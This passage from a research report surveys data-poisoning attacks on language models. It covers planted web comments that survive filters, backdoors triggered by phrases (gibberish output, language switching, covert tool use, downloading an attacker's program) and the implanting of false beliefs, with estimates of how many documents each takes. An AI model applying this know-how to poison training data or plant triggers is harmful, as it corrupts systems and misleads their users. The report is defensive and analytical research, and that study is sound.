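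How much text survived varied greatly with the filters. The table compares Poison Fountain's text with ordinary Common Crawl pages under the published methods for three open datasets.

| Dataset method | Poison Fountain text | Ordinary crawled pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| DCLM-baseline | 0.1% | 0.2% |

DCLM-baseline removed nearly all the false text and nearly all the ordinary pages. The other two methods removed ordinary pages more often than false text, partly because only 28 per cent of the ordinary pages were in English. A rule that requires most words to contain a letter accounted for most removals of Poison Fountain text, but it removed genuine technical documentation even more often.

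The same paper includes a small check on real data. Its researchers found 564 different documents from Poison Fountain and two similar tools in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. They also searched part of FineWeb for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless series of machine-generated pages. The two crawls they searched had archived 36 such pages, and one had reached FineWeb. Their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters passed 3 per cent of archived Nepenthes pages, which would be about one of the 36. A single page is weak evidence, but it shows that planted text can pass through a real data pipeline. The tool's developer ran the site, so the result doesn't show how often other sites would publish a planted comment.

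HALFLIFE's estimate also depends on the software that extracts the text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three extraction programs by running them on the same pages and applying the same filters to the results. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one program, only 39 per cent passed with more than one. Li, Gardner and colleagues suggest combining the results, which would yield up to 71 per cent more training text. This would presumably also let in more planted text, since a page would need to pass with only one of the three programs.

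Graf and colleagues tested one extraction program and one set of filters, both from an open project. The large AI companies don't publish how their crawlers and filters work, so their inclusion probabilities could be much higher or lower than 0.13 per cent. More specialised screening can also miss fluent poison. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge missed most of 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones, although this was fine-tuning data, not pretraining data.

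### When a model rewrites the training text

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text would survive this. They took pages that had passed all the filters, planted text for each of the four attacks by Zhang and colleagues, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

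Rewriting almost eliminated two of the attacks. The gibberish attack's random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of documents, and the private-prompt attack's word-for-word repetitions in 1.0 per cent. In the harmful-request attack, the harmful answer survived in 70 per cent of documents, but the trigger phrase in only 6.7 per cent.

Belief manipulation survived rewriting much better, with the planted claim remaining in 65.3 per cent of documents. A paraphrase is meant to change the wording and keep the meaning, so it disrupts attacks that depend on an odd string of characters but can preserve a false claim such as "the Yangtze is longer than the Nile". About half of the surviving claims lost their question-and-answer form, so rewriting could make a planted comment harder to recognise by turning it into a plain statement in encyclopaedic prose.

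These results come from one rewriting model and one prompt. A developer could instead ask the model to correct errors as it rewrites, but that would work only if the model could identify the false claims.

### Separating comments from articles

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to how developers prepare training data. The simplest is to drop comments when extracting an article's text, or to filter them separately. Trafilatura, a widely used extraction program, already has an option to leave comments out. Dropping all comments would also remove honest discussion, including corrections to the article.

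Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. The comparison would not flag comments that were already there on the crawler's first visit, and most of the comments it flagged would probably be harmless. Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating repetitive comments.

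None of these measures would stop an attacker who publishes the claim as an article on their own site. For false text in general, *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends that developers check factual claims and trace where their data came from. But checking facts automatically is difficult. When six language models looked for errors in Poison Fountain's output, their agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The human reviewers agreed with each other at 0.92 on a similar scale. A model that had already learned the planted claim would be even worse at spotting it, for the same reason that a prior-based check fails.

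## How a fixed number of documents can plant a triggered behaviour

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted a backdoor that made language models of four sizes write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About the same number of documents worked for each size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Making a model state a false claim is a different task, and the experiment does not show how many documents it would take.

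### Why large models looked safer

Earlier researchers described an attack on pretraining by the percentage of the text that the attacker controlled. Zhang and colleagues, who usually poisoned 0.1 per cent, found that their gibberish attack still worked at 0.001 per cent. Because they trained models of every size on the same amount of text, a fixed percentage was also a fixed number of documents. Their results therefore could not show whether the attack's success depended on the percentage or the number.

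Developers train larger models on more text. A common rule, named after the 2022 model Chinchilla, is to use about 20 tokens for each parameter. If an attacker always needed 0.1 per cent of the training data, poisoning a model with 13 billion parameters would take over 20 times as many documents as poisoning one with 600 million. Large models would be safer because few attackers could plant that much text.

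### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the amount of text the Chinchilla rule recommends for its size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data for each of these eight combinations, and trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

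Each poisoned document began with an extract from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 extracts that it had not trained on, with and without the trigger. They then measured the perplexity of what it wrote next, which is high for gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

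The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size, and the models still wrote normally without it. The table compares 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to control 0.1 per cent of the training text, based on the poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
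|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The attack's effect varies more with model size at 250 documents than at 500. In the charts that Anthropic published with the paper, the 2-billion-parameter model poisoned with 250 documents began to produce gibberish about 45 per cent of the way through training. The 600-million-parameter model, the smallest, did so only at about 75 per cent and ended with the weakest backdoor. With 500 documents, the curves for all four models nearly coincide. The minimum for this attack lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, but the researchers tested no numbers in between.

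### From English to German

Souly and colleagues then tried a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after a trigger of three invented Latin-sounding words. To save money, they resumed the training of Pythia 6.9B instead of training new models from scratch. Pythia 6.9B is an open model whose developers had published copies from many stages of pretraining.

A model learns from its training text in batches, adjusting its weights after each one. The researchers varied how many poisoned passages a batch contained and how often poisoned batches appeared, so the poisoned share ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned passages switched language about equally often, whatever the share. However, the attack needed more poisoned passages in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them. The researchers suspect that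 a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

The amount of earlier clean training made little difference either. The researchers took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, from halfway and from near the end, and trained each on batches of only poisoned passages. After four batches of 1,024 passages, all three had learned the backdoor well. That is about 4,100 passages, far more than 250. Packing the poisoned passages together probably raised the number needed, but the result shows that 250 is not a general threshold for backdoors.

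When the researchers resumed training on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly. In one test, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further drop of the same size took longer than the last. The speed also depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no rule from them. Clean training also soon stopped the model from reacting to some phrases that resembled the trigger, which would help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to find by accident.

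### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. They increased the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples hardly changed. A curve they fitted to the results describes how weak the dependence is:

success rate = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

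Here *n* is the total number of examples and *β* is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, a 50 per cent success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 20 out of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the curve does not reliably predict results for much larger datasets.

The language-switching test was repeated on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate of 80 per cent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate, which controls how far each batch changes the weights, mattered much more than the size of the dataset. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The number needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows only if the developer keeps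 the other training settings the same.

### Why clean text does not dilute the poison

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something. A larger model trains on more clean text, which might weaken the poison, but it would also learn more from each poisoned document. Some later results fit this explanation. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a backdoor worked reliably with 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and with 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. That experiment used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

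Efficient learning can't be the whole explanation. When Souly and colleagues kept the model at 600 million parameters but quadrupled its training text from 6 billion to 24 billion tokens, the backdoor still took about the same number of poisoned documents. Clean text seems to do little to weaken this kind of backdoor, probably because it never contains the trigger and so never shows the model anything else that could follow it.

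Clean examples can even strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a copy of the model fine-tuned only on them never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

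Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists help by contrast. If every example has both the number task and the name, the model could associate German with either one, but examples of the task without the name link German to the name. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated examples weakened it, so it may be small in pretraining on varied web text. It also disappeared when there were too few poisoned examples, however many clean ones the researchers added.

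Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation based on a single artificial neuron. They calculate how strongly a trigger must stand out (*α*) for an attack to succeed when a share *π* of the examples is poisoned:

- *α* ∝ *π*^(−1/2) if the model's internal features stay fixed during training
- *α* ∝ *π*^(−1/4) if the model learns its features from the data, as modern networks do

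If the number of poisoned examples stays the same and the dataset grows twentyfold, the poisoned fraction *π* falls to a twentieth. The trigger then has to be about 4.5 times as strong without feature learning, but only 2.1 times as strong with it. Feature learning therefore makes dilution much weaker but does not remove it. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every size and saw almost no dilution, so the formula explains only part of their result.

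### A rare trigger and a well-known fact

Short accounts of the experiment can make it sound broader than it was. Sackley's *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* says that 250 documents are enough to poison a large language model and compares poisoned data to a leak that spreads throughout a plumbing system, although it also mentions hidden triggers. Nolan (2025) explains in *Fortune* that a specific phrase sets off the behaviour. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls the attack a backdoor but doesn't mention that it produced only gibberish.

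Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned models behaved normally unless the trigger appeared. They did not test whether poisoning could make a model accept a false claim, so their results do not show that 250 web pages would convince any model that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

The difference between a trigger and a claim about rivers is competition from other text. As a rough measure, let *m* be the number of planted documents and *c* the number of other documents that deal with the same cue, which is either the trigger phrase or the question about the rivers. The attacker's share of the evidence is then:

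*m* / (*m* + *c*)

Nobody else uses an invented trigger, so *c* is zero and the attacker's share of the evidence is 100 per cent, however large the training set grows. For the rivers, suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 training documents correctly give the Nile as longer. An attacker who adds 250 false ones supplies 2.4 per cent of the evidence. If the training set, including the correct documents, grows twentyfold, that share falls to about 0.1 per cent, and the attacker would need a total of 5,000 false documents to restore it.

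A model also needs enough exposure to the poisoned documents. With 100 of them, the attack failed even though the attacker had supplied all the evidence about the trigger. But the formula shows why a result about triggers may not carry over to a well-known fact. For such a fact, the old assumption that an attacker needs a certain percentage may still be roughly right, if the percentage is of the text on that subject rather than of the whole training set.

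Experiments without triggers are consistent with this. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that corrupted training text worsens a model's predictions on ordinary text, and that the damage grows approximately as a power of the poisoned share. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one of two alternatives. A model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured one 3.0 percentage points more often when the comments made up 0.001 per cent of the tokens, 9.5 points more at 0.01 per cent and 18.6 points more at 0.1 per cent. The preference grew gradually, without the sudden jump seen in the gibberish experiment. This test can't separate the effect of the comments' share from the effect of their number, because the two rose together.

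A claim about an obscure subject faces more competition than an invented trigger, but less than a claim about a well-known fact. If almost nothing online mentions a small company, *c* is close to zero, and a false statement about the company faces little more competition than a trigger would.

Backdoors could also affect a retrieval system. Anthropic suggests that someone might put a trigger on a website so that a backdoored model produces gibberish whenever it retrieves the page. This would spoil the answer without making a false claim more credible. It could also disrupt a prior-based check that puts the retrieved page in the model's prompt for comparison, although the answer the model gives from memory before seeing the page would be normal.

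### Harder behaviours

Later experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but they also show that the number needed varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, secretly use a software tool after a trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples, more than ten times the number needed to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch language.

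The closest follow-up for pretraining is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then post-trained them with clean data to operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the model download and run an attacker's program. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once.

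The researchers first poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training text, or roughly half a million short documents. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 10.5 per cent of requests in the largest model and 2.1 per cent in the smallest. All the models had trained on the same text, so the difference supports the suggestion that larger models learn more from the same poisoned documents. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 1.4 per cent of requests in the largest model, though that figure comes from a single training run.

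That is ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, and the effect was much weaker. The comparison isn't exact, because Hu and colleagues measured the backdoor after post-training and Souly and colleagues measured theirs beforehand. The documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each.

The choice of trigger mattered a great deal. Hu and colleagues used file locations containing a company's name as the trigger. When the poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, the success rate in the largest model was 92.7 per cent at the higher level of poisoning. When the documents imitated conversations with an assistant instead, it was 3.2 per cent. The researchers think the prose teaches the model a false fact, which it later acts on. As with a rare trigger, there was probably little else in the training text to counteract what the model learned, because nothing was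 likely to contradict that fact.

### What remains untested at the largest scale

No one appears to have repeated the gibberish experiment on a model with more than 13 billion parameters. The Olmo 3 team pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, more than 20 times the most that Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, but they base this on a trend measured only in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that they could not afford to confirm it.

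Many of the largest models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Souly and colleagues did not test models of that kind or size, and that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data. It is also unclear how a backdoor would fare in midtraining, when developers give extra weight to high-quality text, or in the full post-training of a commercial assistant.

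Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training text, so the documents did not have to pass a quality filter, which would probably reject pages of random characters. Anthropic considers getting documents into the training data the attacker's main difficulty, and notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Souly and colleagues argue that larger training sets make poisoning easier, because they offer more places to plant the same number of documents. That holds only if developers do not filter more strictly as they collect more text.

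## What it takes to make a model believe a false claim

Coordinated poisoning works only if the planted text changes the model's answer to an ordinary question. Researchers describe a model changed in this way as believing the claim. In practice, a model believes a claim if it:

1. states the claim in answer to an open question on the subject
2. relies on the claim in related reasoning, even when the question doesn't mention it
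3. keeps to the claim when someone challenges it
4. prefers the claim to the truth when shown both

These criteria follow the tests in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which measure "belief depth", the degree to which a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues' criterion for belief manipulation is less strict, so a model could meet it and still abandon the claim at the first objection.

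How deep the belief must be depends on the defence. A planted claim that meets only the first criterion could mislead TrustRAG, which compares pages with the model's own knowledge. Astute RAG has the model choose between answers, which comes closer to testing the fourth criterion. A defence that instructs the model to be sceptical would also test the third.

### Thousands of documents about one claim

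Slocum and colleagues prepared a background story of several paragraphs for each of 24 false claims. A language model then wrote documents that treated the story as true, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained as an assistant, on this mixture, one claim at a time.

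They sorted the claims into four groups, according to how much the model's existing knowledge stood in the way.

| Group | Example of a false claim | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
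| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical facts that conflict with it on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic physics |

For comparison, the researchers also tried stating each claim in the model's prompt, and using a technique called AlphaEdit to alter the weights directly.

One of the claims was that cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. To see whether a model would use this claim in related tasks, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each response matched the false claim or the truth. Models trained on the false documents consistently used the planted claims, except the egregious ones, in practical tasks like the oven code. Models that had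 the claim in their prompt did so too, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

Training and prompting differed in their effects when the researchers challenged the models. Beliefs planted by training mostly survived, though the egregious ones again held up less well, while prompted models often abandoned theirs. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that made the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

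A retrieved page also reaches the model through its prompt, so this contrast suggests what an attacker would gain by poisoning the training data as well as the retrieved pages. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger found a similar difference with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. When the original model went along with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Copies trained on 10,000 documents about the claim stated it as their own knowledge and held to it more firmly when challenged. Neither experiment used retrieved web pages, which a model may treat differently from instructions in its prompt.

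A model can meet one criterion for belief and fail another. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. TrustRAG, which compares retrieved pages with the model's memory, might accept a page about that law, while a defence that had the model critique the page might reject it.

Longer reasoning had a negligible effect on how often a model gave the false answer. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case the model noted that 350°F was the common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F. It changed its answer partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. The researchers suggest that developers have not trained models to question what they already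 believe, so models trained to do so might behave differently.

### Looking for the belief inside the model

A model could learn to repeat a claim while still representing it internally as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it processes a statement. If **h** is the list of numbers at a chosen layer, the probe estimates the probability that the model represents the statement as true:

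P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*))

The researchers fitted the weights **w** and the constant *b* on 200 general-knowledge questions with known answers, then applied the probe to the planted claims. For most claims outside the egregious group, the probe classified the false statement as true and the original fact as false. Prompting produced much the same result, but the prompted models easily abandoned the false claims when challenged, so passing this probe is weak evidence of a deep belief.

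A stricter test gave a more mixed result. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 facts they had not planted in the test. For each of the 60 subjects, they fitted a probe to separate true from false on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. The probes still identified most of the planted falsehoods, but they missed every one about events after the model's cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. For those claims, the probes could not reliably distinguish the planted falsehood from real knowledge.

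Even a successful probe may be detecting something other than disbelief. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the researchers think the probe partly relied on this difference.

Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in a model's middle layers as it answered. In a model trained on documents about one false fact, these words stayed weak for that fact but surfaced for other false facts. Training on the documents also made the models much worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist, although their scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed. Training so heavily on one fiction may have caused this, and the same documents scattered through a large training set might not.

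### Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to find out how many it takes to make a model believe a claim. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. They tested no number in between, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range.

With 10,000 documents, the models reliably gave the false answer to open and multiple-choice questions about subtle claims and events before the cutoff. Adding more documents continued to make the false answer more likely for egregious claims and on the hardest test, in which the model read full accounts of the false and true versions and chose the more likely one. Astute RAG has the model make a similar choice, so an attacker might need more documents to get past it than to change the model's answer to a plain question.

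In open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones believed the planted claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones. The researchers also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on invented conversations and found strong belief, especially in the largest. They think larger models generalise better from the same amount of data, as Souly and colleagues also suggest.

But Slocum and colleagues trained a finished model directly on these documents, which made up half the data in that round of training. In pretraining, ten thousand such documents would make up less than 0.0001 per cent of the 5.9 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3. Scattered among other text, they might have less effect, because the model's weights would be adjusted many times between one and the next, and the model would also be trained on true accounts of the subject. But a model early in pretraining has not yet learned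 the truth, so the false documents have less existing knowledge to override. It is unclear which difference matters more, so the figure of 2,000 to 10,000 documents can't be applied directly to documents planted on the web.

### False text mixed with true text

Developers sometimes update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested what happens when that text contains both true and false versions of the same facts. For each fact, they chose a plausible wrong answer, such as "tiger" for the fastest-running animal. They wrote both versions in several styles, including news reports and forum posts. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 facts.

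They measured belief as the model's preference for the correct answer *y*⁺ over the false one *y*⁻ after a question *x*:

ΔLL = log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*)

A negative value means that the model prefers the falsehood. The table shows how often the models actually wrote the false answer.

| Share of passages that were false | False answers |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
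| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives a rate above 55 per cent when 50 to 100 per cent of the text is poisoned, but the detailed results reach that level only at 90 per cent poisoning. The poisoning percentages refer to text about the tested facts, not to all of a model's training data, so they are a rough guide to how much false text it takes to outweigh true text on the same subject. With equal amounts of true and false text, the truth still had an advantage, presumably because the models had learned it earlier.

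Models tended to switch from true to false answers suddenly, after a long period of stability. Those trained only on false passages had visibly shifted after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues put this at about 100,000 tokens, but their figure of 1,024 tokens per step would make it about a million. Each step processed four sequences, so if every sequence held one passage, the models had read about 4,000 passages by then, or fewer than 80 for each fact.

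That is far below the range found by Slocum and colleagues, but it marks only the first visible shift in small models whose update included no true text on the subject. The beliefs were also shallower. Early in training, the models could give a coherent false explanation for a false answer. After more than 1,000 steps, they still gave the false answer, but their explanations broke down into fragments and repetition. The abstract describes overall performance as undamaged, although scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell sharply. Such a model meets the first criterion for belief but may be too damaged to meet the second.

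Poisoning did not entirely erase the correct answers. Copying internal states from an unpoisoned model into a poisoned one, mostly at late layers, restored the right preference in up to 56.8 per cent of cases. This worked less well where the false preference was strong.

Training on the falsehoods in English also reduced correct answers in Russian, a language not used in the update, but more of the errors were unclear responses rather than the planted falsehood. Slocum and colleagues found a stronger effect in their much larger model, which gave planted answers about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. A claim planted in English could therefore reach people who ask in other languages. Neither experiment tested whether a claim planted in a language with little text would spread to English.

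### A small share of medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues studied a much smaller share of false text in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article. According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by an American health agency, they added medical misinformation to a popular training dataset. The misinformation made up 0.001 per cent of the data. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

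This experiment is closer to web poisoning than the work of Slocum and colleagues is, because the false text was a tiny part of a large dataset. But a general rise in harmful completions doesn't show that the model believes a particular claim. A model might give more bad medical advice overall and still answer most questions about a given vaccine correctly. The measure also doesn't show whether the model would defend a false statement or prefer it to a true one. Carew, in a digest for physicians, says that using only one training dataset is a significant limitation.

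The unchanged benchmark scores matter for coordinated poisoning because a developer who relied on them would have no reason to suspect the model, and might keep using its memory to check retrieved pages.

If each document is 500 tokens long, 0.001 per cent of a training set of 100 billion tokens is 2,000 documents, but the same share of a training set the size of Olmo 3's is 118,000. It therefore matters a great deal to an attacker whether a planted belief depends more on the poisoned documents' share of the training set or on their number.

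### Plausible claims and varied wording

Slocum and colleagues examined 24 false claims, and the best predictor of success they found was the probability the model gave to the false answer before training. This probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in most of their measures of belief. The model's own rating of a claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, was a weaker predictor.

By this standard, the claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile is probably easier to plant than the claim that the Thames is. Both the Yangtze and the Nile are among the world's longest rivers and they are close in length, so a model is likely to give the wrong answer some probability from the start. The claim about the Thames would conflict with much of what the model has learned about Britain.

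The variety of the documents had little effect on how models answered direct questions. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many instructions were used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same background story. Models trained on these gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as the others, but were much less likely to apply the claim to related problems. Paraphrases might therefore be enough to make a check fail if it relies on asking the model a direct question.

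Repeating documents could partly replace adding new ones. When the researchers kept the amount of training the same but repeated a smaller set of documents, the model's belief in the more plausible claims barely fell. For one egregious claim, the model gave false answers to 80 per cent of open questions after training once on 40,000 documents, and to 50 per cent after training repeatedly on 2,000. Deduplication would remove many repeated pages from web data, but Olmo 3's developers repeated the pages that scored best for quality, so a false page with a high score could still have appeared more than once in its training data.

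The apparent authority of a source had little effect. Models believed the claims just as strongly when the documents cited real experts and institutions, or none, as when they cited invented ones. Even a notice at the top of each document saying that someone had written it to make models believe something false reduced belief only in the egregious claims. When asked, the model could tell from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still changed its answers.

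A developer who labelled suspicious pages and kept them in the training data might therefore gain little protection. The experiment doesn't show that fact-checking articles spread the claims they correct, because its documents argued for the false claim at length beneath a short warning. A fact-check spends most of its text explaining why the claim is wrong.

The comments that Graf and colleagues planted were too short for the detailed stories in these documents. A comment can state that the Yangtze is longer, but it has little room for an invented survey, the supposed history of the error or its consequences. Slocum and colleagues found that plain explanatory text worked less well than the same amount of text in full documents such as articles and reports. Results from long synthetic documents may therefore overstate what the same number of comments could do.

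### The Yangtze and two obscure tributaries

The amount of true text on a subject affects how many false documents an attacker needs. If *c* training documents give the correct answer and the attacker wants false ones to make up a share *s* of the total, the number required is:

*m* = *c* · *s* / (1 − *s*)

Suppose again that 10,000 training documents correctly describe the Nile as longer than the Yangtze. An attacker would need 10,000 false documents to supply half the text on the question and 90,000 to supply 90 per cent, the level at which Churina and colleagues saw mostly false answers. If the claim were instead about two remote tributaries whose lengths only 20 documents compare, the attacker would need 20 false documents for half the text and 180 for 90 per cent.

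For the tributaries, the greater difficulty may be supplying enough false text for the model to learn the claim at all, whereas for the Nile and the Yangtze it is overcoming the true text. A model that has read 180 documents about two obscure rivers among trillions of tokens may not remember which is longer. If the results of Slocum and colleagues carried over to pretraining, the attacker would still need thousands of documents about the tributaries, even with almost no true text to outweigh.

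Churina and colleagues found that concrete, frequently mentioned facts shifted more towards the false answer than specialised ones did, which seems to contradict this comparison. However, they used the same mixture of true and false passages for every fact, which removed the advantage a famous fact usually has of more new text about it. The result suggests that earlier learning alone gives a famous fact little protection. Its protection may depend on true accounts continuing to appear in the text that developers use for later training.

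### How many documents a belief takes

The table collects the evidence on how much false text it takes to change a model's answers. The last row comes from the small model that Graf and colleagues trained on planted comments.

| Experiment | Stage of training | Amount of false text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | Continued pretraining | Perhaps 80 short passages per fact | First visible shift towards false answers |
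| Slocum and colleagues | Further training of a finished assistant | 2,000–10,000 documents per claim | Model states the claim, and often uses and defends it |
| Alber and colleagues | Training on a large general dataset | 0.001% of the data | Harmful completions up by 4.8% |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Pretraining | 0.001% of tokens | Favoured alternative chosen 3.0 percentage points more often |

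The best available estimate is that it takes a few thousand to about 10,000 documents to make a model believe a plausible claim that little other text contradicts. This estimate comes from further training of finished models, so the number for pretraining could be considerably lower or higher. Implausible claims take more documents, and contradicting a well-documented fact might take tens of thousands or more. None of these experiments supports the idea that 250 documents are enough to create a lasting belief. Slocum and colleagues saw little effect from 500, even though they trained their models on those documents in concentrated form.

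No one appears to have shown that implanting a belief takes a constant number of documents, as Souly and colleagues nearly did for their backdoor. Slocum and colleagues varied the number of false documents but did not test them against growing amounts of true text on the subject. Churina and colleagues varied the share of false passages, but their corpus contained only the tested facts. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, the number and share of planted comments rose together.

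The number of false documents needed may not stay constant for well-documented subjects, because a larger training set usually contains more true text about them. A fixed number might still be enough for a claim about a subject that hardly anyone writes about. Researchers could test this by pretraining models of several sizes on the same number of false documents, while separately varying how many true documents about the subject each training set contains.

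## Whether planted beliefs survive post-training and distillation

People use a model only after its developer has post-trained it, so a claim planted in pretraining reaches them only if it survives post-training. The claim may also have to survive distillation, because developers make many smaller models by training them on a larger model's outputs. Slocum and colleagues planted their false claims in finished assistants, so their results don't show whether a claim planted earlier would last.

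### From pretraining to a finished assistant

Zhang and colleagues were the first to track the effects of poisoned pretraining data through to a finished assistant. They trained models of five sizes, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with a separate set of models for each of four attacks. They then fine-tuned every model on example conversations, some of which showed safe replies to harmful requests, and finished with preference tuning on the same data.

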